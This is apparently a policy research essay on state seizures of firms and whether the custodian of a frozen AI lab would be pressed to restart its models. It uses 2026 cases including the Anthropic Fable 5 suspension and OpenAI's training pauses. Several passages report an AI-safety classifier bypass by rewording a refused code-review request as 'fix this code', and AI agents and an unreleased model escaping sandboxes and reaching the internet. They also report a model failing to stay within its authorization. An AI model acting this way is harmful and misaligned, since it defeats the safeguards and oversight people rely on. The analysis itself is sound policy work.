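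The European Commission approved the capital on several conditions, including that Germany present a plan by the end of 2023 for cutting its stake, the law firm CMS reported. Interfax's *В Германии начали приватизацию национализированного подразделения "Газпрома"* reported that Germany must sell at least 75 percent by 2028 and put SEFE's value at about €6 billion. The government had considered breaking SEFE up completely or merging it with another energy company, Liberal.gr's *Γερμανία* reported. The government opened the sale process in the autumn of 2026.

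Kommersant's *Германия начала реприватизацию бывшей «дочки» «Газпрома»* reports that SEFE made a profit of €289 million in 2025 but that investors were not very interested. One reason for caution is a contract that requires SEFE to pay for Russian liquefied gas even if it stops importing it. Laege, now SEFE's chief executive, has also warned that the company's role in energy security may rule out some buyers, so the policy use that justified the takeover also makes it harder to end.

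Germany has yet to end a similar trusteeship. In September 2022 the ministry put Rosneft's German companies under the same regulator because suppliers, banks and insurers were refusing to deal with them, which endangered the refineries the companies part-owned, as the law firm Oppenhoff (2022) explained. After several extensions, the ministry made the trusteeship indefinite in February 2026, according to the Bundesnetzagentur's *Fiduciary management*.

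Ukraine acted on a larger scale in November 2022, when its government used martial law to take over shares in five companies: the oil producer Ukrnafta, the refiner Ukrtatnafta, the aircraft-engine maker Motor Sich, the truck maker AvtoKrAZ and the transformer maker Zaporizhtransformator. The defense ministry received the shares, and the prime minister said the companies had to work around the clock for the country's defense. The government promised to return the shares or pay for them once martial law ended. It wanted more fuel, engines, trucks and repairs to the power grid, so its purpose was the same as Truman's in 1946.

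### British Steel

In March 2025 the Chinese company Jingye began consulting workers on closing its British Steel plant at Scunthorpe, which it said was losing £700,000 a day. The plant has Britain's last two blast furnaces, which make new steel from iron ore. A blast furnace runs continuously for years, and restarting one that has cooled with molten material inside may be impossible or too expensive, so the government had only weeks to decide whether to intervene.

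Parliament met on a Saturday in April and passed the Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act. The Act let ministers tell British Steel how to use its assets, but they did not take a stake in the company, according to LBC's *British Steel taken into public ownership to 'protect the UK’s national interest'*. They used the powers to secure raw materials and keep the furnaces lit. By May 2026 they had provided £484 million of working capital, according to Outlook India's *Why Britain's Steel Nationalisation Is Triggering A Diplomatic Row With China*.

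The National Audit Office put British Steel's cost to the government at about £1.3 million a day, according to Eastern Eye's *Why the UK has taken British Steel back into public ownership*. That is roughly £475 million a year, or about £175,000 for each of the 2,700 jobs at risk. The jobs alone could hardly justify that, and ministers mainly argued that railways, construction and defense needed a domestic source of new steel. Without one, Business Secretary Peter Kyle said, Britain would be "at the mercy of international markets", according to NDTV's *UK Nationalises British Steel, Takes Control From China's Jingye*.

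In one of the clearest examples of policy use, a firm's owner wanted to close its furnaces because of losses, but the state paid to keep them running to support the wider economy.

The government paid the company's bills for fifteen months while Jingye still owned it. During that time, the government looked for private investors and negotiated with Jingye, without success. A new law received royal assent on 15 July 2026, and the state took ownership the next day. It appointed new directors to stabilize the works and plan a move to lower-carbon steel, and Kyle promised that the government would cover operating costs for the immediate future.

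An independent assessor will decide whether Jingye gets compensation, and Kyle has said the company may get nothing. Legit.ng's *British Steel Nationalisation Sparks Compensation Battle with Chinese Firm* reported that draft rules for that decision were due in the autumn. Jingye has called the offer "virtually zero" and begun consultations under an investment treaty, according to Global Times' *China's Jingye Group demands full compensation from UK over British Steel nationalization* (2026).

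With both SEFE and British Steel, the government started with temporary control and ended up as owner. Ministers could direct each company without owning it, but keeping it in business took large sums that private lenders would not provide. Once public money was supporting the company, ministers had less reason to leave the shares with the previous owner.

### Nexperia

Nexperia makes simple chips used in very large numbers in cars and consumer electronics. It is based in the Netherlands but owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, and it has an important factory in China. In late September 2025 the Dutch economics minister invoked a Cold War law on the supply of essential goods because he feared that Nexperia's knowledge and production would leave Europe. His order let him block decisions about the company's assets, technology and staff, but Nexperia's managers still ran the business and its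 factories could operate as usual.

The Enterprise Chamber, an Amsterdam court that deals with company disputes, soon imposed stronger control. In October it suspended Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, who was also Wingtech's founder, and placed Wingtech's shares in Nexperia under a Dutch administrator. Nexperia's European managers had complained about Zhang, and the claims against him included placing large orders with another company he owned. His lawyers portrayed him as a successful businessman leading the company through geopolitical trouble.

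China then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory. Honda had to stop making some cars, and companies including Mercedes-Benz looked for other suppliers, according to The Independent's *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia*. China lifted the ban after President Trump met Xi Jinping in late October. In November, less than two months after issuing the order, the Dutch government suspended it as a "show of goodwill".

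But the minister had no power to suspend the court's measures, which stayed in force. IO+'s *Dutch court orders investigation over Nexperia's conduct* (2026) describes a company split between its Chinese operations and its European and Southeast Asian ones. The Chinese unit accused headquarters of cutting off its supply of wafers, the silicon discs from which chips are made. Headquarters replied that the Chinese unit was ignoring instructions. So an intervention meant to protect production had helped to disrupt it, though the owner and the Chinese government share the responsibility.

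In February 2026 the Amsterdam court ordered a full investigation. A Chinese court later froze 2.14 billion yuan ($318 million) of assets belonging to Nexperia and a Dutch equipment maker, according to China Daily's *Dutch chip firm assets frozen by China court* (2026). On 11 November the Dutch court ordered Wingtech and Zhang to stop interfering with Nexperia's business and to respect the court's appointees, according to Reuters' *Dutch court orders extra measures in Nexperia-Wingtech fight* (2026).

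Wingtech will appeal the Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia, which it says has no force in China. Penalties for disobeying the ruling are capped at €300 million, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026). The appointees plan to ask investors whether they would buy a stake in Nexperia, Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reported.

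The minister gave way within weeks because he had to consider foreign policy and the car industry. The court had a narrower question to decide, which was whether the company was being run properly. Its custodian was still in place more than a year later. A government that wants a seizure to survive diplomatic pressure might do better with a custodian whom ministers cannot remove.

### Does this amount to a precedent for a freeze?

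In all six cases, the government acted because it feared losing production:

| Case | What threatened production | What happened to government control |
|---|---|---|
| US coal mines, 1946 | A strike | Owners got the mines back after thirteen months |
| US steel mills, 1952 | A planned strike | The Supreme Court ended it after eight weeks |
| Gazprom Germania, 2022 | A liquidation order, then insolvency | Nationalization, with a sale now under way |
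| Five Ukrainian firms, 2022 | War and the need for military supplies | Return or compensation promised after martial law |
| British Steel, 2025 | The owner's plan to close the furnaces | Nationalization in July 2026 |
| Nexperia, 2025 | A feared move of production out of Europe | Minister's order suspended, court's custodian still in place |

The legal powers reflect this purpose. Truman's wartime law applied when production was interrupted, and Germany could wipe out SEFE's old shares only to protect gas supplies. A custodian who used such powers to leave a firm idle would defeat their purpose. Britain's 2026 law is broader, since ministers may nationalize a steel company when they consider it in the public interest. Parliament passed it to keep a steelworks open, though in principle ministers could use it to take one over and close it.

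These cases can't show how rarely governments seize firms to stop their activities, because they are drawn from supply emergencies, when governments usually want to restore supply. A government can also stop an activity more easily by banning it or withdrawing a license, which leaves the owner to bear the cost. Japan's nuclear regulator kept TEPCO's reactors off without owning any shares in the company. A government would have more reason to seize an AI lab if it did not trust the owner to obey a ban or feared that someone would copy the model weights and run them elsewhere.

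The Dutch order comes closest to that situation, because its main purpose was to stop things from leaving. But the Netherlands wanted Nexperia's factories to keep working while it guarded the technology inside them. A frozen lab's custodian would have to guard the technology and also refuse to use it, at a time when the US government has already pressured AI firms over military use of their models.

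Ministers could say that Britain might never get British Steel's furnaces back if they let them go out. That argument for keeping a firm running is weaker for an AI lab, because stored weights do not decay and a government can postpone a restart without losing the models. During the delay, though, the lab would probably lose staff, and its models would become less valuable as competitors improved theirs.

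In at least one counterexample, governments took custody of a firm to limit what it could do. The firm was IG Farben, a German chemical company that had supplied Hitler's war effort. American forces seized its plants in their zone of occupation in July 1945, and that November the four Allied powers passed a law putting the whole company under their control. Their aims included destroying plants used only for war, using others for reparations, breaking up the company's ownership and controlling its research.

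The circumstances were exceptional, because the Allies had just defeated Germany and no German government existed to demand the company's output. Even so, the Allies did not keep most of it idle, because Germany needed chemicals and medicines and the western Allies soon wanted its economy to recover. Many of the plants in the west kept running or reopened, and in the early 1950s the western Allies divided them among several successor companies, including BASF, Bayer and Hoechst.

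## Would the custodian of a frozen AI lab be pressed to restart its models?

No government has frozen an AI lab, but in June 2026 a US government order took two of the most capable American models offline. Nobody took over the company that made them, and most of its business carried on, but the order resembled a freeze because it stopped the use of powerful models on national security grounds. The government withdrew the order after 18 days.

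### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic, a San Francisco AI company, released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests likely to help a hacker. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to some members of Project Glasswing, its program for organizations that defend computer systems.

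On 12 June the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from both models. US export law treats sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the country as an export, so the order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

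The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest shareholders, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security and read their paper, described the method in iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*. The researchers gave the models code with known or deliberately planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review it for security issues but complied when asked to "fix this code", and the researchers manually turned its output into scripts that tested the fixes. Anthropic acknowledged that in one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Officials were reportedly also worried that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos 5, according to Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model*.

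The models came back in stages. On 26 June the department let more than 100 American companies and institutions use Mythos 5 again, as Reuters' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (2026) reported. The department lifted all the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a stricter classifier. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

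### Who wanted the models back?

Computer security specialists organized the most visible campaign. Two days after the order, a group led by Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, published an open letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and the national cyber director. It soon had 126 signatures, according to SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access*. The signatories argued that defenders needed the best AI to find and fix flaws before attackers found them, and that Chinese models were "only months behind".

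Many of the signatories used such models at work, so they had some interest in the outcome. They described Mythos-class models as "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, which suggests the order achieved little. But if other models could do the same work, defenders were also losing little, which weakens the signatories' argument. The order could hurt defenders while doing little to stop attackers only if the suspended models were somewhat better than the rest and attackers, who don't obey export rules, had something nearly as good.

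Parts of the government lost access too. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) reported that Mythos 5 was no longer available to some analysts at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects classified networks. A US official said the agency's red teams, which attack its own networks to find weaknesses, had lost access as well. Government agencies were reportedly among the institutions that regained access on 26 June.

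Investors and ordinary users also stood to gain from the models' return, Fortune (2026) pointed out, but it is unclear how much any of these groups influenced the decision. In his letter allowing the partial return, Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" (Zimmermann, 2026, *US releases Anthropic's Mythos to companies after block*). When he lifted the remaining controls, he cited Anthropic's agreement to detect and address security problems proactively, among other commitments, DW reported. He also presented the review as support for American leadership in AI (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

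### How good a guide is this case?

The suspension probably makes a restart look easier than it would be for a whole lab. The government had objected to a narrow problem that a better filter could fix. Anthropic tested the method on weaker models and found that they could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tried could write the same demonstration. The company had an interest in that result. Moussouris agreed that the requests were defensive, though Anthropic had chosen her to assess the paper. If a government froze a lab because its models pursued goals of their own, or could help someone make a biological weapon, there might be no similarly narrow problem that engineers could fix in two weeks.

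Anthropic also had no custodian. It kept its managers, staff and computers, wanted to restart, and talked to officials every day. In a seized lab, the person negotiating for a restart and the person who had to approve it might both be government appointees. That could make a restart faster, because the two would have fewer conflicting interests, or slower, because nobody would answer to shareholders.

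Finally, the order left much of Anthropic running. Its older models stayed in service, so most customers could use those instead. A frozen lab would also have stopped training.

### Would the armed forces ask for access?

The US Defense Department has already tried to override an AI company's restrictions on military use. In July 2025 it signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with four AI companies, including Anthropic, according to Harris and Cho's brief for Congress, *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. In the talks that followed, the department wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic asked to exclude mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. It thought current models were too unreliable for such weapons.

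On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, until that Friday to agree. Otherwise the department would either declare the company a "supply chain risk" or invoke the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the government direct private companies to meet defense needs. The second threat implied that the military could not do without Claude, even though the first implied that Claude was too dangerous for it to use.

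Accounts differ on what the department would have demanded under the act. Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026) reported a plan to make Anthropic tailor its model to the military's needs. Bloomberg's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) cited sources who described using the existing software without the company's agreement. The difference matters because, as Rozenshtein argues in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (2026), whether the law allows such an order depends on exactly what the government asks for.

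Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its technology, and in early March Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws. Anthropic challenged both designations. In August a federal court in California ruled that one was unlawful retaliation against the company for speaking out, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Anthropic had challenged that ruling by mid-November.

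Part of the appeals court's reasoning could be used against a freeze. The government had shown that Claude once refused to answer researchers at an agency, and that Anthropic had objected to a potential military operation. The judges found it reasonable for officials to fear that people might die if a model stopped cooperating during an operation, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). A commander who depended on a frozen lab's model could make the same argument to its custodian, because a model that is switched off can't help with an operation either.

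During the dispute, other officials wanted Anthropic's newest technology. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported that in April the White House was discussing how agencies could use Mythos Preview, an earlier version of Mythos 5. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the NSA already had it, even though it is part of the Defense Department. The government was arguing in court that Anthropic's tools endangered national security while one of its main intelligence agencies was using them.

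A custodian would find it harder than Anthropic did to refuse such requests. Anthropic was a private company that could turn down a contract and sue. A government appointee would probably have no separate owner to protect and might be removable at will, as FHFA's director has been since 2021. Anthropic's two exceptions would also last only as long as the custodian chose to keep them.

The dispute also shows that the government doesn't always put capability first. It cut itself off from one of the leading AI companies, at least officially, because it disliked the terms. It could do so partly because it had alternatives. By May 2026 the Defense Department had agreed to use AI from xAI, Google and six other companies on its classified systems. The military would therefore push much harder to restart a lab whose models were clearly the best than one whose models had several equals.

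### The argument from China

People who want a restart can also argue that China will keep developing AI during the freeze. The security specialists made this argument within two days of the June order. *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders* (Stan, 2026) reports their claim that a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI was filling the gap. In October, 17 former national security officials asked the Washington appeals court to reconsider its ruling on Anthropic. They warned that the ruling could limit the government's access to advanced AI while the country competes with China, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

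Anyone can test part of this argument by comparing published Chinese models with American ones. But the signatories of the June letter also thought it likely that China's government had private capabilities beyond those of the published models. A custodian could hardly disprove that, and officials who had secret evidence might be unable to share it. A military rival also makes a restart urgent in a way that Northern Rock's lending never was, since no foreign government would have gained an advantage if the bank had stopped lending.

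The comparison with China can also support a freeze. If Chinese spies could steal the weights of a model in daily use more easily than those of one locked away, running the model might help China catch up. Officials worried about foreign access to Mythos 5 in June, and the order was at least meant to prevent it.

### What would a day of freeze cost?

Anthropic filed a prospectus for a public share sale on 26 October 2026, which makes it possible to estimate the revenue that a freeze would stop. It reported revenue of $16.29 billion for the first half of the year, including $11.56 billion in the second quarter, according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing*. thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, gives a figure of $16.8 billion for the third quarter, from a Bloomberg report rather than the prospectus. Dividing by the number of days gives the following:

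| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Revenue per day |
|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | $53 million |
| Second | $11.6 billion | $127 million |
| Third | $16.8 billion | $183 million |

Switching off every model would stop about $127 million of revenue a day at the second-quarter rate, the latest in the prospectus, and about $67 billion over a full year at the third-quarter rate. These are upper limits, because a freeze might leave older and less capable models in service. The June suspension cost much less because such models stayed in service and Anthropic had been selling Fable 5 for only three days when the suspension began.

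Lost revenue also differs from lost profit. Anthropic's operating profit in the second quarter was $974 million, or just under $11 million a day. It would lose only that much if its costs stopped along with its sales, but many of them would continue. Anthropic has committed to spend more than $500 billion on computing over about a decade, and it must pay much of that whether or not it uses the computers, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*. Spread evenly over ten years, $500 billion is $137 million a day.

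Anthropic has about $131 billion, according to thezvi, which would cover payments at that rate for a little over two and a half years, not counting staff pay. After that, the custodian would need to get public money, find another use for the computers, or restart the models. Renting the computers to other companies might reduce the bill, but the most likely customers would be rival AI labs, so a freeze at one lab could help others move faster.

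If Anthropic had to pay for all of its computing while frozen, its daily bill would be about 80 times the £1.3 million a day that Britain spent to keep British Steel open.

### Customers who depend on the models

More than 11,900 customers each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in revenue in the year to the end of September 2026, up from about 950 the year before, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. They included more than half of the Fortune 500. The five biggest customers accounted for about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. A custodian and members of Congress would hear from these companies immediately.

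How long customers kept up the pressure would depend on how easily they could switch. Anthropic warned investors that many large clients had no long-term contract, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*. A company that uses Claude to write software could probably move to another lab's model within weeks, though it might have to test and adjust its systems. After that, it would have little reason to care whether Claude came back. Customers who needed something only the frozen model could do would keep complaining.

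The loss to the wider economy would therefore be smaller than the loss to the lab, as long as other labs were open and had spare computers. If a government froze all the leading labs at once, customers would have no other lab to switch to. A custodian would then face much stronger demands for a restart, probably from all the customers together.

### Would a public stake make a freeze harder?

Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed that the federal government take a 50 percent stake in AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, according to a video published with Zimmermann's report. Some investors recently valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*. Half of that would be about $750 billion, nearly twice the Treasury's claim on Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac.

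Most of that value depends on the company selling AI in the future. If the models stayed off for years, the stake might be worth little more than the lab's remaining cash. A government that had planned to spend the proceeds from selling the stake would have a financial reason to restart the models. Japan's government had a similar reason to restart TEPCO's reactors, because it was counting on selling its TEPCO shares to pay for decontamination.

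A state stake could also have the opposite effect, because a government with half the votes might be able to keep a lab closed without seizing it. The private owners of the other half could still sue, but the state would already have a say on the board. Which effect was stronger would depend on how much the government's budget relied on the stake.

A similar problem arises if the government seizes the lab without already owning a stake, because the former owners would demand compensation. If the government had to pay anything near $1.5 trillion, it would own an asset that earned nothing, and opponents would ask every year why the government didn't use it. That cost might also persuade the government to order the lab to stop instead of seizing it.

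Anthropic has a smaller plan of its own, to put 5 percent of its shares into an Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, according to Kahawatungu. Those shares would be worth $75 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. The state would not hold them, but whoever the fund supported would also lose money in a freeze.

### Restarting in the name of safety

A custodian might resist commercial pressure but find it harder to refuse people who wanted the models for safety. The security specialists argued in June that if a model can find thousands of flaws in the software that hospitals and power companies use, leaving it off means leaving some of those flaws for an attacker to find.

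This argument is strongest shortly before rivals reach the same level, because defenders could use the time to make repairs. It depends on defenders getting access first and on their repairs keeping up with the flaws the model finds. If the model finds 1,000 flaws and the owners of the software fix 600 of them before the findings leak or a rival model appears, attackers gain a list of the other 400. A custodian would need some evidence about those numbers before agreeing, and that evidence would usually come from the users who wanted access.

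Researchers would also ask the custodian to run the models. They can study stored weights to some extent, but to learn how a model behaves they have to run it on tasks. Before the government lifted the June controls, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards on Fable 5, which required running the model.

OpenAI gave a clearer example in the autumn, when it ran AI agents to find out whether it was safe to resume training its most capable models. It had stopped the training after one of its research models got limited internet access in September. It then had teams of agents try to escape from their restricted environments. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents found previously unknown flaws and reached the live internet. OpenAI used the results to repair its systems and then ended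 the pause.

Running the models only for tests would still count as a restart of a frozen lab, though a very limited one. If the custodian refused, it could be unable to show that the models were dangerous or that a repair had worked. But each approved test would keep staff and equipment ready, and a good result would become an argument for wider use.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI also provides some evidence that a company can leave a valuable model alone. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that in August the company slowed its training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. According to OpenAI's September post *Path to Astra*, the company paused one kind of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold until 28 August.

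The September pause was broader. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and stopped most other work in which those models could use software tools. It resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, and announced this on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*.

Both pauses therefore ended within weeks, and the company decided when. OpenAI stopped voluntarily even though every day of delay could help a competitor, so commercial pressure can be resisted. But OpenAI paused only to repair the systems and then continue. Outside evaluators found further weaknesses in its internal systems. The company told them it had patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

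OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of restraint, because it involved giving up a product. In September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had shelved the model's planned October release. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorized to do. Unlike a training pause, the decision had no announced end. It was also easier than freezing a lab, since OpenAI could keep selling the earlier GPT-6 Astra.

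Competition limits how much AI companies will slow down. In September Amodei called for AI developers to slow down, but Anthropic doesn't intend to do so alone, according to thezvi's reading of its prospectus. A custodian would be freer than Amodei in one respect, because it would not have to keep up with rivals to attract investors. Whether it used that freedom would depend on who appointed it and what they wanted.

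### Would state control speed AI up or slow it down?

People who expect state control to speed AI up usually have a military project in mind. In June 2024 the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted in *Situational Awareness* that the government would take charge of the most advanced AI work within a few years. He thought it should, largely to protect the technology from theft and stay ahead of China. That November the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" program to develop AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. On this view, a seized lab would get more money, more electricity and better security, and would soon develop AI faster than before.

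Others expect the opposite. Harris and Cho told Congress that the actions against Anthropic had raised concerns about discouraging US AI innovation. Fortune described the arrangement after the June order as essentially a licensing regime, in which companies need government approval before releasing a leading model. OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 that month at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted extensive safety testing but objected to the government "picking the customers".

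The former officials who wrote to the appeals court feared instead that if the Defense Department could punish companies for setting limits on their models, companies would stop setting them. State pressure would then make companies less cautious with AI, whether or not AI developed any faster.

Each of these predictions found some support in 2026, because parts of the same government wanted different things. The Commerce Department held models back, the Defense Department wanted fewer restrictions, and the NSA used whatever models it could get. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the administration's approach volatile. The effect of state control on a lab would therefore depend heavily on which department held it, because a custodian under the defense ministry would hear mostly from people who wanted to use the models,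 while one under a safety regulator would hear more about the risks. A freeze would start with instructions to stop, but those could change, as they did at Northern Rock, which was told to shrink until its owner changed its mind less than a year later.

### How a model differs from a bank or a reactor

Some pressures on a frozen lab would be familiar from other seized firms. But the model itself is an unusual thing to keep idle:

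| | Mortgage lender | Nuclear reactor | Blast furnace | AI model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condition after years idle | Loses savers, staff and brokers | Usable if someone pays for upkeep | May be impossible to relight | Weights unchanged, but outdated |
| Can someone copy it? | No | No | No | Yes, the weights are files |
| Can part of it restart? | Yes, for example with safer loans | Yes, one reactor at a time | Barely | Yes, even for a single user |
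| Could a restart stay secret? | Hardly, since it needs borrowers | No | No | Yes, if the use is small |

Because people can copy a model, control of the lab doesn't guarantee control of the model. Anthropic sells access directly and through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and there may be separate versions on government systems. In the Washington case, the Defense Department dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government model after delivery, which suggests that such a version might keep working whatever a custodian decided. Defense One's sources also thought the NSA might still be able to use earlier versions of Mythos under existing arrangements. A custodian would have to find out who held copies before it could be sure the models were off.

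A partial restart is also easier at an AI lab than at a bank or power plant. TEPCO had to satisfy a regulator and a governor before it could start even one reactor, and the public soon heard about each alarm. The custodian of an AI lab could let ten analysts at one agency use a model without any change visible from outside. Anthropic at first gave only about 40 organizations access to Mythos Preview and named only 12 of them. The public learned from anonymous sources that the NSA was one of the others. A custodian could likewise make the first exception to a freeze long before the public knew about it and could object.

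Small exceptions are hard to contain too. Unauthorized users reached Mythos in April through an outside contractor, according to the OECD's *Unauthorized Access and Security Concerns Over Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026). They gained access to the model rather than a copy of its weights, but the incident shows that access can spread beyond a short list of approved users. After the partial return in June, critics complained that nobody knew how the government had chosen who was on the list.

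Agencies that want an advantage have good reason to ask for access early, because a frozen model loses its lead as rivals improve. Suppose a lab is six months ahead when the government freezes it, and its rivals keep improving at the same pace. An agency that gets access after two months has a tool that nobody else will match for another four. After six months, it could buy something just as good from another company. Early requests would also reach the custodian when it knows least about the risks.

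The reason for the freeze may weaken at the same time. If the worry was that criminals might misuse the model, keeping it off protects fewer people once criminals can get an equally capable one elsewhere. The owners and customers could then argue that the freeze was only costing money. That argument would not work if the worry was about the model's own behavior, since a rival's model might be equally capable but better controlled.

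An outdated model would also be worth less, so its owners and the government would increasingly want the lab to train a new one. Anthropic's business plan relies on using AI to help build better AI, and the company warned in its prospectus that it would lose to rivals if this failed, according to thezvi. After a year or two, the custodian might face less pressure to restart the old models and more pressure to resume training. Training would carry more uncertainty than restarting the old models, because nobody could test a new model before it existed.

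## What could hold a custodian to a freeze?

A custodian who believes in a freeze may resist pressure to restart for a while, much as DeMarco resisted pressure to reduce mortgage principal. A freeze that has to outlast one official needs a firmer basis than that official's beliefs. No legislature seems to have written a law to keep a seized firm shut, but governments have tried several ways of holding custodians and rescued companies to a narrow task.

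### The cheapest way to close a bank

When an American bank fails, the FDIC can pay the insured depositors and sell the assets itself, or pay another bank to take over some or all of the business. Before 1991, it weighed the cost against other goals. In the 1980s, regulators often let troubled banks stay open, which in many cases increased the eventual losses. Congress responded with the least-cost rule in *12 USC 1823*, which requires the FDIC to choose the method that is "the least costly to the Deposit Insurance Fund". Banks pay for this fund.

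Suppose a failed bank has some deposits above the insurance limit of $250,000 per depositor. One buyer offers to take all the deposits, which would cost the FDIC $150 million. Another offers to take only the insured ones, which would cost the FDIC $90 million. The FDIC must accept the second offer, even if the uninsured depositors include local employers who then can't pay their staff.

The rule has an exception for systemic risk, which means a danger to the financial system as a whole. The Congressional Research Service's *Bank Failures* (2026) sets out what it requires:

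- At least two-thirds of the FDIC's board and two-thirds of the Federal Reserve's board recommend it in writing.
- The Treasury Secretary, after consulting the president, determines that the cheapest method would seriously harm the economy or financial stability and that the FDIC's plan would reduce the harm.
- The Secretary documents the decision and notifies Congress within three days.
- The Government Accountability Office (GAO) reviews the case, and the failed bank's regulator reports on how it supervised the bank.
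- Banks repay any loss to the FDIC through a special charge.

Officials have invoked the exception six times. Five were during the crisis of 2008 and 2009, and none of those involved a bank in FDIC receivership. Two were programs open to all banks, although Congress had clearly meant the exception for failing ones. In 2010 Congress limited it to receiverships.

The sixth use came in March 2023, when the FDIC guaranteed the uninsured deposits of Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank at an estimated cost of $16.7 billion. Silicon Valley Bank failed on a Friday, and officials announced the guarantee that Sunday. The need for several approvals did not slow them much, because everyone who had to approve the guarantee feared the same bank run. GAO found it unclear how the financial system would have fared without the guarantee.

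The rule may also have weakened without anyone invoking the exception. The legal scholar Ohlrogge suggests that the FDIC got used to selling failed banks whole during the 2008 crisis and then decided on its own to rescue uninsured depositors whenever it could. He finds two earlier periods of similar drift, which Congress ended in 1951 and 1991.

A freeze would be easier to check than the least-cost rule, because whether a model is running is a fact, while the cheapest way to handle a bank depends on estimates. But a custodian could similarly weaken the freeze over time by counting more and more uses as "testing" or "maintenance". A law could prevent some of this by defining maintenance as storing, copying and checking the files, and by requiring formal approval each time anyone runs a model.

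### Conditions from Brussels

European Union law generally bars governments from giving companies subsidies that distort competition, unless the European Commission approves. During the financial crisis, the Commission approved bank rescues subject to conditions. It capped how much some banks could lend, banned others from buying competitors, and made several sell parts of their business. If a bank broke the conditions, the Commission could order the government to recover the aid.

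The British government owned Northern Rock and wanted it to lend more, but it could not on its own lift the European Commission's limits on the bank's lending and prices.

The conditions were still negotiable. Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS), which was mostly state-owned after its rescue, had to sell more than 300 branches by the end of 2013. A sale to Santander collapsed in 2012, and the Commission extended the deadline to the end of 2017. RBS then abandoned the branch sale, and the Commission instead accepted a package of about £775 million to help smaller banks compete. RBS did sell other businesses as required, including its insurer, so the conditions partly held.

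The Commission could fairly argue that the package served its purpose, which was competition. An outside body usually defends the aim in its mandate but may give way on everything else. The governor's veto in Niigata ended similarly once his own questions were answered. If a government froze a lab until other countries accepted similar limits, a regulator that could consider only the safety of the lab's models might approve a restart before those countries had agreed.

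### Keeping ministers at arm's length

In November 2008 the British Treasury set up a company, UK Financial Investments (UKFI), to manage its shares in rescued banks. UKFI was supposed to act like a commercial investor, leaving the boards to run the banks and keeping ministers out of lending decisions.

Ministers soon bypassed it. In early 2009 the Treasury negotiated directly with RBS and Lloyds over insurance for their bad loans, and obtained promises of £25 billion and £14 billion of extra lending over the following year. In 2013 a parliamentary commission on banking standards said the arm's-length relationship disguised direct government control. The US Treasury also gained influence over FHFA by contract.

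UKFI had little protection, because the Treasury owned it and set its terms. Its staff and operations moved to another government company, UK Government Investments (UKGI), on 31 March 2018, according to UKGI's *Relationship Framework Document*. UKFI carried out the commercial part of its job, selling the last of the government's Lloyds shares in 2017.

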